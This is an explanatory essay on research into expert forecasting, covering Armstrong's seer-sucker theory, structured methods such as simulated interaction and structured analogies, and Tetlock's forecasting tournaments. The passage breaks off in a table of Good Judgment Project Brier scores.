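# J. Scott Armstrong and Philip Tetlock on expert forecasting

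## Armstrong's 1980 claim that expertise adds little to forecasts

The researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Philip Tetlock spent much of their careers studying how well experts predict the future. Both reached discouraging conclusions about experts who rely on their own judgment, and both then looked for better ways to forecast.

Armstrong (1937–2023) was an industrial engineer at Eastman Kodak before he earned a doctorate at MIT in 1968 and joined the marketing department of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He founded the *Journal of Forecasting* in 1982, according to his obituary in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing*. In 1980 he published *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, a magazine article arguing that clients waste their money on expert forecasts. He later ran experiments on structured methods, which are fixed, tested procedures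 for turning what people know into a forecast.

Tetlock, a psychologist, earned his doctorate at Yale in 1979, taught at Berkeley and Ohio State, and moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2011, according to the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he tested the forecasts of 284 specialists, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project looked for people and procedures that forecast better.

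### Terms and scoring

Unaided judgment is forecasting from knowledge and experience without following a tested procedure. Even a very good economist is using unaided judgment when she reads the latest figures, thinks about them and tells a client to expect a recession.

To test whether an expert's forecast is useful, a researcher must compare it with something else, such as a novice's forecast or a simple rule. A simple rule is a mechanical forecast, such as "no change" or the base rate (how often an outcome has occurred in similar cases). If it rained on 30% of April days in past years, the base rate gives every day next April a 30% chance of rain. A weather expert whose forecasts are no more accurate than that adds nothing to what anyone could look up.

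Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is useful but limited. The April rule, which gives every day in April the same chance of rain, is perfectly calibrated if next April resembles earlier ones, but it doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards calibration and also the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add up the squares. This is the form that Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) used in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a paper from Tetlock's group. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event, and therefore 20% to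 its not happening, and the event happens:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether or not the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the 80% forecast scores 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized.

The rule also gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes in an 80% chance, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Claiming certainty gives an expected 0.40, and saying 50% gives 0.50. In general, for a belief *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

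Some authors use a shorter version for yes-or-no questions that counts only one of the two outcomes. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that this version gives exactly half the value, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each one uses.

Much of the evidence Armstrong had in 1980 was cruder than this, consisting of counts of right and wrong forecasts or comparisons of investment returns with the market average.

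### The theory and its scope

Armstrong called this the "seer-sucker theory," a pun on the fabric seersucker. However much evidence accumulates that seers do not exist, he wrote, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers." This claim about customers rests on a claim about accuracy, that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change. The second claim is the one that matters for the comparison with Tetlock.

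Armstrong's claim was about forecasts of change. He thought experts were useful for assessing a current situation, and he accepted that such assessments play an important part in forecasting. His theory therefore covers a physician's guess at how long a patient will stay in hospital, but not the physician's diagnosis.

Armstrong accepted that some knowledge helps. His article includes a sketched curve of accuracy against expertise. The curve climbs steeply at first, so a complete novice does worse than someone who knows a little. It then goes flat, and a dotted branch slopes downward to allow for the possibility that great expertise makes forecasts worse. Armstrong thought the curve goes flat very early. In a shorter version for business readers, *How Expert Are the Experts?* (1981), he suggested that an introductory course in the subject is enough to reach that point.

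The studies used different measures of expertise: education, experience, reputation, previous success and people's own descriptions of themselves. Tetlock's project later used one of these, previous success, to pick its best forecasters.

### The studies

Most of the evidence came from finance. Armstrong's most detailed example was the 1933 paper *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, for which the economist Alfred Cowles reviewed 255 editorials by William Peter Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for predicting the market. Hamilton forecast 90 changes in the market between 1902 and 1929 and was right 45 times. Cowles also found that 20 insurance companies, 16 financial services and the forecasts in 24 financial publications all did slightly worse than the market average over periods between 1928 and 1932.

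The Hamilton result has not held up well. In *The Dow Theory*, Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) reexamined the same editorials and concluded that Hamilton's timing was good once they adjusted for risk. Cowles had compared Hamilton's returns with those of a portfolio always fully invested in stocks, although Hamilton's advice often reduced investors' risk by keeping them out of the market. Using the riskless rate of return as the benchmark, Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar found that his ratio of right to wrong calls was better than chance. According to *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Cowles made an exception to his general finding in 1944, when he accepted that one forecaster, whom he did not name, had a record of success too long to attribute to luck. Armstrong listed the 1944 paper as further reading but did not mention the exception.

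Any generalization from finance also calls for care because share prices, unlike most things experts forecast, already reflect what a great many traders know. An analyst can understand a company far better than a layperson and still fail to predict its share price, because other well-informed people have already acted on the same knowledge.

The psychological studies fit Armstrong's curve better. Austin Grigg had PhD psychologists, trainees in psychology and undergraduates listen to 10-minute interviews with three clients, then predict how each would fill out three personality tests. The PhDs and the trainees were equally accurate, and both groups did significantly better than the undergraduates. Bernard Levy and E. Ulman showed paintings by 48 psychiatric patients and 48 other people to mental health professionals, students and people with no experience in the field. All three groups did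 better than chance at telling the patients' paintings from the others, but accuracy did not rise with experience.

Guessing how a client will answer a questionnaire, or whether a painter is a patient, is closer to assessing a current state than to forecasting change, and Armstrong had said experts might assess current states well. If experience doesn't help even there, that counts against the value of expertise, but it is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

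A study by Roy Johnston and B. F. McNeal comes closer to testing Armstrong's claim. Over 18 months, they asked 12 professionals (six social workers, five psychologists and one physician) to estimate how long each of 379 psychiatric patients would remain in hospital. Scores ranged from 63% to 86% correct, and the more experienced professionals were no more accurate. With only 12 people, however, a correlation between experience and accuracy would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a weaker relationship. If the range of scores reflects more than luck or differences in the patients they saw, some of these professionals were much better at this task than others, and it was not possible to tell which from their years of experience.

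Later research has mostly supported Armstrong on clinicians. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that experience improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical experienced clinician would be more accurate than about 55% of less experienced ones. One of the largest effects in their data, 1.71 standard deviations, came from a study that compared people with considerable clinical experience to people with none. These results roughly match the curve Armstrong drew, in which accuracy rises early and then levels off, except that they suggest accuracy keeps improving slightly with further experience.

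Armstrong reported three studies in which experts did come out ahead, each time by a little:

- Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) asked 26 experts in the social and natural sciences to forecast 123 events in their fields, and found a small but statistically significant correlation between expertise and accuracy.
- George Wise (1976) checked 1,556 predictions about social, technological, economic and political change that had appeared in the United States between 1890 and 1940. People with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders.
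- Robert Winkler (1971) found that sportswriters forecast football scores a little better than graduate students and faculty members did. Bookmakers were slightly better again.

The first two deserve more weight than Armstrong gave them, because they are among the few studies in the review that resemble forecasting world events. By contrast, Avison and Nettler looked at what the public had predicted in nine polls taken between 1959 and 1971, and found that people with more schooling were no better at forecasting change. Armstrong replied that an advantage visible only in large samples has no practical value to someone hiring a single expert. This seems right for a client who wants one forecast, but it is less convincing for a government or an insurer that relies on thousands of them, because a small advantage adds up.

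### Why experience might not help

Armstrong's explanation was that experts learn poorly from experience, because people look for evidence that supports what they already think and neglect evidence that contradicts it. His main illustration was an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason. Wason gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing other sequences. He told them whether each one fitted. Someone who suspects the rule is "add two each time" will typically propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident with each similar sequence. But the rule was only that the numbers increase, so every sequence built on "add two" fitted and could not expose the mistake. Proposing 1, 2, 7 would have exposed it, because that sequence breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one. Only about 25% of Wason's subjects found the rule. When he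 let the others try again, about half kept looking for confirmation of the rule he had just told them was wrong.

This shows a weakness in people generally. To explain why experts gain nothing from extra knowledge, Armstrong needed evidence that expertise makes the weakness worse, or at least fails to cure it, and he had less evidence for that. Loren and J. P. Chapman gave 32 clinicians contrived data that lacked the relationships clinicians tended to expect. The clinicians saw them anyway, and had trouble seeing real relationships even when these were dramatic. Nonexperts expected the same false relationships, so the study is better evidence that expertise fails to cure the weakness than that it makes it worse. Another experiment does support the claim that expertise makes it worse. People with high expertise rejected valid evidence against their views, while people with much less expertise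 used it and improved.

Armstrong suspected that many clients who keep paying for expert forecasts want protection more than accuracy, since nobody can blame a manager who consulted the best expert available. He cited a study of New York courts, which accepted psychiatrists' judgments about which patients were dangerous in 87% of cases, despite research showing that psychiatrists could not tell. In another of his examples, however, the clients would apparently have done better to listen to the experts. Administrators at six Michigan hospitals ignored experts' forecasts of how many beds they would need, mostly because they expected to need more, and ended up with 50% too many.

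### The 1980 advice

Armstrong's best-remembered advice is to hire the cheapest expert, since paying more does not buy more accuracy. He also advised clients to use several experts and to choose ones with no personal involvement in the situation. He cited Robin Hogarth, who studied how to combine opinions and recommended using at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten.

Armstrong thought the most important step was probably to actively look for evidence against one's own forecast. He recommended a method the geologist T. C. Chamberlin described in 1890, in which the forecaster considers several competing hypotheses and judges between them instead of advocating one. Evidence against one hypothesis may then count in favor of another. His advice in the 1981 version was more practical. He advised experts to write down why their forecasts might be wrong and to list alternatives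 covering the range of possible outcomes, and clients to average the predictions of several cheap experts. He added that businesspeople could often do without outside experts because they and many of their employees already had more than the minimum expertise needed.

The evidence for these remedies was much weaker than the evidence for the problem they were meant to address. Wason's experiment shows that people fail to look for contrary evidence, but it does not establish that telling experts to look for it improves their forecasts. Armstrong also noted that scientific training did not seem to correct this habit.

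### How far the review can go

The strength of a review like this is its breadth. Researchers in several fields, with different methods and no common purpose, repeatedly failed to find a large advantage for experts, and one flawed study, such as the one on Hamilton, does not overturn that overall result.

Armstrong did not explain how he had searched for studies or which ones he had left out, and he did not combine their results into a single estimate. He wrote that he could find no study showing an important advantage for expertise, but how much that tells us depends on how hard he looked. He considered whether journals might prefer surprising results showing that experts are useless. He thought this unlikely because Michael Mahoney had sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper that differed only in their results and found a strong bias toward the version that agreed with accepted opinion. This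 is a reasonable argument, but it rests on one experiment.

A bigger problem is that the review mixes different tasks. A finding that PhDs match trainees at predicting questionnaire answers and a finding that investment firms trail the market may not measure the same thing, and neither is much evidence about whether a specialist on the Soviet Union could have foreseen its collapse. Most of the comparisons were also between experts and other people. Outside finance, the review has little on whether experts can beat a simple rule, which is a separate question because experts and novices could be equally accurate even if both were poor forecasters.

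Armstrong conceded much of this. He wrote that the conditions under which the theory holds "are not well known" and that it might not apply to all areas of forecasting. He asked for a change in the burden of proof, so that experts who sell forecasts in a given area would have to show that their expertise makes those forecasts more accurate.

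## Experiments on experts, novices and structured methods

Armstrong's 1980 review contained little on how well experts predict the decisions that governments, companies and unions make in conflicts with one another. Kesten Green, who founded four companies before he became a forecasting researcher, began testing this in New Zealand in the early 2000s. He used material from Armstrong's earlier experiments, and the two later worked together.

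### The 2007 experiment

In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. Participants read a description of a real conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. The eight conflicts ranged from an employee's complaint about her pay grade to a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts that people might recognize.

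The experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%. Picking at random would have given 28%. Experts with more experience did no better than those with less (29% against 36%), and forecasts made with high confidence were right less often than those made with low confidence (28% against 41%). Green and Armstrong also asked some novices how often each decision would occur in similar conflicts, to see whether thinking about frequencies would help. Accuracy was 33% either way.

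Eight conflicts are too few to show that expertise is worthless. Even if every forecast were independent, the 3-point gap between experts and novices would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the experts' true advantage could be as large as 14 points. The uncertainty is greater still because the same people judged several conflicts. For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) obtained 96 unaided solo forecasts from a pool of only 41 experts. The gaps for experience and confidence come from even smaller groups. They give no sign that either quality helps, and they are only weak evidence that either does harm.

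Experts and novices also worked under different conditions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes an earlier study of game theorists, who specialize in the mathematics of strategic choice. Students received their material in class, and some were paid volunteers. The game theorists received theirs by email and were unpaid, and only 21 of the 558 Green approached sent back a forecast. Busy experts may have hurried, though in Green's later data the game theorists who spent longer were no more accurate.

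Still, the result is bad enough to matter to a client, because the experts would have been wrong more often than right even with a 14-point advantage over novices.

### Simulated interaction

Armstrong's main remedy for this kind of problem is simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and the decision they reach is the forecast. One of Green's eight cases was a nurses' strike. Management had offered the nurses a much smaller raise than it had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green ran the simulation as follows:

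1. He wrote a description of the dispute, a description of each role and a list of possible decisions. The chief negotiators on both sides helped him.
2. He gave each player one role, to adopt before reading about the dispute. Each group had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator.
3. The players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and negotiated. Groups that had not settled within 30 minutes had to accept the mediator, which imitated a new employment law.
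4. When they reached a decision or ran out of time, the players marked the option on the list that matched their decision, or the one they thought they would have reached.

Of the 22 groups, 18 arrived at the real agreement. To turn many simulations into one forecast, the administrator takes the most common decision.

Green then combined the results for all eight conflicts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports these percentages of correct forecasts:

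| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker seeks to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Alltel bids for the telephone company CenturyTel | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
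| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Compared with students' forecasts, role-playing cut the share that were wrong from 69% to 38%, a reduction of 45%. The reduction would be almost the same (44%) compared with the experts in the 2007 experiment. Few people expected this. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the accuracy of each method, the median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for novices.

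Accuracy varied widely between conflicts. Students judging alone were right 64% of the time about the nurses but only 5% about the artists, which is much worse than guessing. They followed intuitions that fitted some conflicts and misled them about others, so their near-chance average depends partly on which conflicts the researchers chose.

A single case can change a conclusion. In 2002 Green included a sixth conflict, over a drug company's handling of the product Panalba, and game theorists outscored students 37% to 28%. He later dropped the case because Armstrong argued that it involved no interaction between parties. Without it, game theorists scored 28% and students 27%.

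The advantage of role-playing is much more robust. Role-players were more accurate than both students and game theorists in all eight conflicts, and the probability of beating the game theorists in all eight by chance is about 0.004. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight. The study used 10 to 22 role-playing groups per conflict and 492 people in all. Running that many groups is a lot of effort for one forecast, but not much if the alternative is a strike or a war.

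The tests may have been easier than real use, however, because Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended. Someone forecasting a live dispute has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and could leave out the decision the parties eventually make.

Armstrong and Green think role-playing works because nobody can follow all the moves and countermoves of a conflict in their head. They tested this by asking people to think through each party's role without acting it out, and accuracy did not improve. They concluded in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (2018) that people have to interact for the exercise to be realistic enough.

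### Structured analogies

Simulated interaction works with students who know nothing about the subject, but structured analogies needs experts because it uses their knowledge of past cases. An administrator describes the situation to between five and 20 experts, who work independently. Each expert lists similar cases, rates how similar each one is and reports how it ended. The administrator then forecasts the most common outcome among the experts' top-rated cases.

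Suppose ten specialists in labor relations consider the nurses' strike, and six of them say the case they find closest ended in a compromise. The forecast is then a compromise, even if most of the specialists personally expect the nurses to lose.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested structured analogies on the eight conflicts. The method gave the right answer 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided experts. Its error was about 21% lower than that of unaided experts and 25% lower than guessing. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) uses the comparison with guessing. In the 44 forecasts from experts who knew two or more analogies, error was 39% lower than guessing. Accuracy reached 60% among those who also had direct experience of their closest analogy.

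Experience may therefore be useful when a procedure makes good use of it. It is hard to be sure, because Green and Armstrong did not experimentally vary how many analogies experts knew. People may recall parallels more easily for ordinary conflicts, which may also be easier to forecast by any method.

Other researchers have tested versions of structured analogies on different problems:

- Dan Lovallo and colleagues had people identify and rate films similar to 19 unreleased ones, then forecast box office revenue from how the similar films had done. Their errors were less than half those of regression models.
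- Magne Jørgensen studied teams estimating the cost of software projects. The teams that recalled similar projects in detail had errors 82% smaller than teams that recalled none and estimated the total directly, but there were only two such teams.
- Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues forecast the results of two government programs. A loosely structured version reduced error by only 8% compared with unaided judgment, while a version in which the experts met as a group reduced it by 54%.

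These results suggest that analogies help beyond the original eight conflicts, but they don't show by how much. The success of the group version also seems to conflict with Armstrong's advice against face-to-face meetings and his earlier finding with Green that collaboration made no difference.

### Delphi, decomposition, contrary reasons and averaging

Armstrong also recommended several methods that others had developed. One was Delphi, in which a panel of experts gives anonymous forecasts with reasons. An administrator sends everyone a summary, the experts revise their forecasts, and after two or three rounds the median becomes the forecast. Experts can learn from each other's arguments without having to agree with the most senior person. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi beat traditional meetings in five studies, matched them in two and lost in one. It also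 beat ordinary surveys of experts in 12 of 16 studies and tied in two.

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts that are easier to estimate. A company might forecast the size of its market and its own share separately, then multiply the two. In three sets of experiments that Donald MacGregor reviewed, decomposition reduced error by 36%, 50% and 67%. But participants were estimating unknown facts, such as how many pieces of mail the US Postal Service had handled the previous year, so the experiments did not test whether people can foresee change. Estimating a software project is closer to real forecasting. Jørgensen's software teams that estimated a project piece by piece had errors 49% smaller than those that estimated the total directly.

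In 1980 Armstrong told experts to look for evidence against their own forecasts, with little evidence that this would help. By 2015 there was some evidence that it did, though the gains were small. Asher Koriat and colleagues had people answer general knowledge questions and say how confident they were. Writing reasons for and against each answer reduced error by 11%, and writing a single reason against it reduced error by 4%. Writing a reason in favor made little difference. Stephen Hoch studied real forecasts and found that students predicted their own job offers and starting salaries more accurately when they wrote down why the outcome they wanted might not happen.

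The simplest method is to average several people's forecasts with equal weights. Suppose one expert expects a candidate to get 48% of the vote, another expects 56%, and the candidate gets 51%. The experts miss by 3 and 5 points, while their average of 52% misses by 1. If both had guessed too high, the error of the average would equal the average of their errors. The error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller whenever they err in opposite directions.

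In Armstrong's review of seven studies, with panels of four to 79 experts, averaging the experts' forecasts gave a 12% gain over the typical expert. The gain was the same for forecasts by 12 to 15 experts in each of three US presidential elections. The improvement is modest but very reliable, and averaging takes little effort. These results don't show that the average beats the best expert on the panel, although a client usually can't tell in advance who that is.

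Andreas Graefe found that voters' combined expectations of who would win had 32% less error than the typical individual expert's forecast across six presidential elections. Part of that advantage must come from comparing a crowd with one person, so a fairer test of expertise would compare a crowd of voters with a crowd of experts.

### The Golden Rule

In 2015 Armstrong, Green and Graefe grouped these methods under one principle, the Golden Rule of Forecasting, that forecasters should be conservative. By this they meant that a forecast should be consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods.

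They had started with the narrower idea that uncertain forecasters should predict less change. They gave it up because existing knowledge sometimes supports predicting a large change. If a baked bean company with a small market share cuts its price by 20%, the conservative forecast is that its sales will rise, because predicting unchanged sales would ignore what economists know about how shoppers respond to prices.

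This definition is sensible, but it makes the rule hard to test, because people who disagree about what the cumulative knowledge is can make opposite forecasts and both call them conservative. Armstrong and colleagues did, however, derive 28 testable guidelines from the rule, such as avoiding unaided judgment and combining independent forecasts. They found 105 papers with relevant comparisons, of which 102 supported the guidelines. They also asked the researchers they cited whether the findings were described correctly, and 84% of those they could reach replied.

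On average, following a guideline reduced error by 31%. *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2015), a reply to critics, states that a single violation is likely to increase error by 44%. The two figures are roughly equivalent, since a 31% reduction takes error from 100 to 69, and going from 69 back to 100 is an increase of about 45%.

Individual guidelines have much less support than the total of 105 papers suggests. Seven of the 28 had no direct evidence. Only 20 had a measured reduction in error, and ten of those figures each came from a single paper. The 45% reduction for avoiding unaided judgment is Green's role-playing result, and the 8% reduction for writing contrary reasons comes from Koriat's general knowledge questions. The 57% reduction for structured analogies comes from only three papers, including the one with two software teams. By 2018 Armstrong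 and Green put the average reduction at about 40%.

The overall average also gives every guideline the same weight, so one paper on one guideline can count as much as 14 papers on another. Weighting the guidelines by the number of papers behind their figures lowers the average from 31% to about 25%. The weighted average still mixes comparisons with students, typical experts and statistical models, so a client can't use it to work out how much a particular forecast would improve.

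Reported improvements can be confusing even within one set of experiments, because the baseline for the percentages changes. In 2018 Armstrong and Green wrote that simulated interaction had reduced error by 57% relative to unaided experts in the eight conflicts. The published averages, 62% correct for simulated interaction and 32% for unaided experts, imply a reduction of 44%. They also described structured analogies as 41% more accurate than unaided judgment. Structured analogies averaged 46% correct, which is about 44% more correct answers than unaided judgment but only about a 21% reduction in error.

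Much of the evidence also comes from people who were promoting the methods. In 2005 Green could find no comparisons of methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts except his own and Armstrong's, and the 2018 accuracy figure for simulated interaction still came from Green's eight cases. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 paper, 119 came from Armstrong's earlier studies. Armstrong also handled the paper for the journal. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a comment published directly after the paper, he wrote that he had told Green the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong was open about his role, and there is no sign that it distorted the results. But it makes tests by people with no stake in the methods more valuable than another test by Armstrong or Green.

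Other forecasting researchers sympathized with the Golden Rule but doubted that it was as general as its name implied. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is There a Golden Rule?*, accepted its main ideas but thought it addressed the "average" situation. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, questioned its scope and raised the problem of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues replied that critics had challenged neither the logic nor the evidence. That reply does not fully answer the objection, because a method can reduce error on average and still fail in the rare cases that matter most.

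### What Armstrong still wanted from experts

Armstrong and Green objected only to experts' unaided forecasts. In the 2018 checklists, they wrote that topic experts "can play a vital role in forecasting" when a tested method uses their judgments.

They also specified that unaided expertise has no apparent value when two or more important causes are at work and experts do not get frequent, well-summarized feedback on their predictions. In other situations, experience can produce good rules of thumb. Their example was the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after judging correctly that he could not make it back to the airport.

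The main checklist lists 15 methods, nine of them based on judgment, and the knowledge each requires. Structured analogies require experts who know about similar events, Delphi requires experts who know the subject, and simulated interaction requires only players with normal human responses. The forecaster marks every method that suits the problem, uses several of them and combines the results.

In judgmental bootstrapping, another method on the list, the forecaster asks experts to make predictions for a set of cases, fits a statistical model to those predictions, and then uses the model in place of the experts. The model applies the experts' reasoning more consistently than they do, because people get tired and distracted. In 11 comparisons, such models were more accurate than unaided judgment eight times and less accurate once. In that one case, the experts had relied on an irrelevant factor,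 and the model reproduced their mistake.

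## Tetlock's forecasting tournaments

Green and Armstrong tested experts on eight past conflicts. Tetlock asked about many more real events and collected probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Expert Political Judgment

Starting in the mid-1980s, Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking people who analyzed politics and economics for a living to forecast events in those fields. The 284 experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience.

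In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided the probability among them. For example, a country's GDP might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, the skill of giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

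This format probably explains why writers disagree about the size of the study. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* puts the total at roughly 28,000 predictions, as quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. A press review of the book puts it at 82,361. The larger number seems to count each probability separately, since dividing it by three gives about 27,450 answers, close to the smaller number.

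Tetlock compared the experts with four benchmarks:

- **Random guessing.** Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimp" gives each of the three outcomes the same probability. The experts barely beat it.
- **Dilettantes.** These were experts forecasting outside their own field. Specialists struggled to do better than they did.
- **Undergraduates.** Psychology majors at Berkeley did far worse than the experts and also worse than the chimp.
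- **Simple rules and models.** Rules that extended the recent past into the future beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

Overconfidence alone can make students who know something about politics do worse than chance. With three outcomes, the chimp's Brier score is always 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.67. Someone who puts 100% on one outcome scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, so they must be right two-thirds of the time to match the chimp. A student who is always certain and right half the time knows much more than the chimp but scores 1.0. The experts were overconfident too. About 27% of the events they called certain didn't happen, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened.

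These results look a lot like the curve Armstrong drew in 1980, with novices at the bottom and little difference among people who know more. Tetlock makes a similar claim in a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's review of the book, saying that beyond a "stark minimum," expertise in world politics adds more to overconfidence than to accuracy.

Tetlock stated his agreement in a 2007 comment on Green and Armstrong's conflict experiment. He had found in his own data that experience, academic discipline and access to classified information did not improve accuracy, and that the returns to knowledge diminished early. He also reported that experts who made balanced use of analogies were more accurate, which is encouraging for structured analogies.

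### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of reasoning did predict their accuracy. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, and foxes if they knew many smaller things, distrusted grand theories and pieced together evidence that might conflict. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

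Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount they should have under probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence justified lowering their confidence from 80% to 60%, a typical fox would lower it to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%. Hedgehogs protested that their forecasts had almost come true, or that they had erred on the safe side. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defenses, and foxes still scored higher.

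In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The experts' probabilities, which had added up to 100%, now added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes, apparently because foxes could imagine almost any scenario happening. Even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Armstrong had advised experts to list alternatives covering the range of outcomes. This result suggests that doing so can make forecasts less accurate if experts overestimate how likely each alternative is.

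Experts' style matters less to a client with a large panel. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly canceled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. This supports Armstrong's advice to average several experts.

### Were the questions too hard?

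The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. He pointed out in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had avoided questions that experts would consider dumb. This removed the questions on which experts agree, so the study showed overconfidence about controversial matters but not about a field's core findings. In a later Econlib post (2007), Caplan added that the answer options helped the chimp, meaning the random guesser. A guesser choosing among three sensible ranges for GDP growth can't make the absurd forecasts that an expert would know to avoid.

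Caplan is right that leaving out easy questions makes experts look worse compared with chance. But it does much less to explain why they did worse than simple rules, which were applied to the same questions. Adding easy questions would have raised the rules' scores too, since predicting "no change" is usually correct when the answer is obvious.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) partly reply in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They argue that questions can also be too easy to reveal skill. For example, it took no special skill to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons. But they also complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, and deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps. Tetlock is partly responsible for that impression, because *Superforecasting* describes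 the average expert as "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee."

The experts may also have been able to forecast better than they did. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues note that the study was not designed to bring out people's best performance. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so their results did not affect their reputations. Unlike that study, the next project was a real competition.

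### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which listed Armstrong on its advisory board.

A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could update their answers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which reasonable forecasts fell between 10% and 90%. Caplan's point about excluding easy questions applies here too.

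The project won. Its best method did 60% better than the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone, and 40% better than the other groups. The 40% margin is hard to interpret, though. Tetlock told a class for Edge (2015) that the other groups had the right research expertise but were mismanaged.

The project's randomized experiments are better evidence about what works. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, cover the first two years and 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training:

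- none;
- scenario training, which taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees;
- probability training, which taught them to start from similar past cases, average existing estimates and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work in one of four ways. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, some joined online teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

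Both kinds of training helped, probability training more so. Teams beat people who could only see others' forecasts, who in turn beat people working entirely alone. The second year repeated the most successful conditions and added teams made up of the best forecasters. These were the average Brier scores at different points in a question's life:

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
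|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
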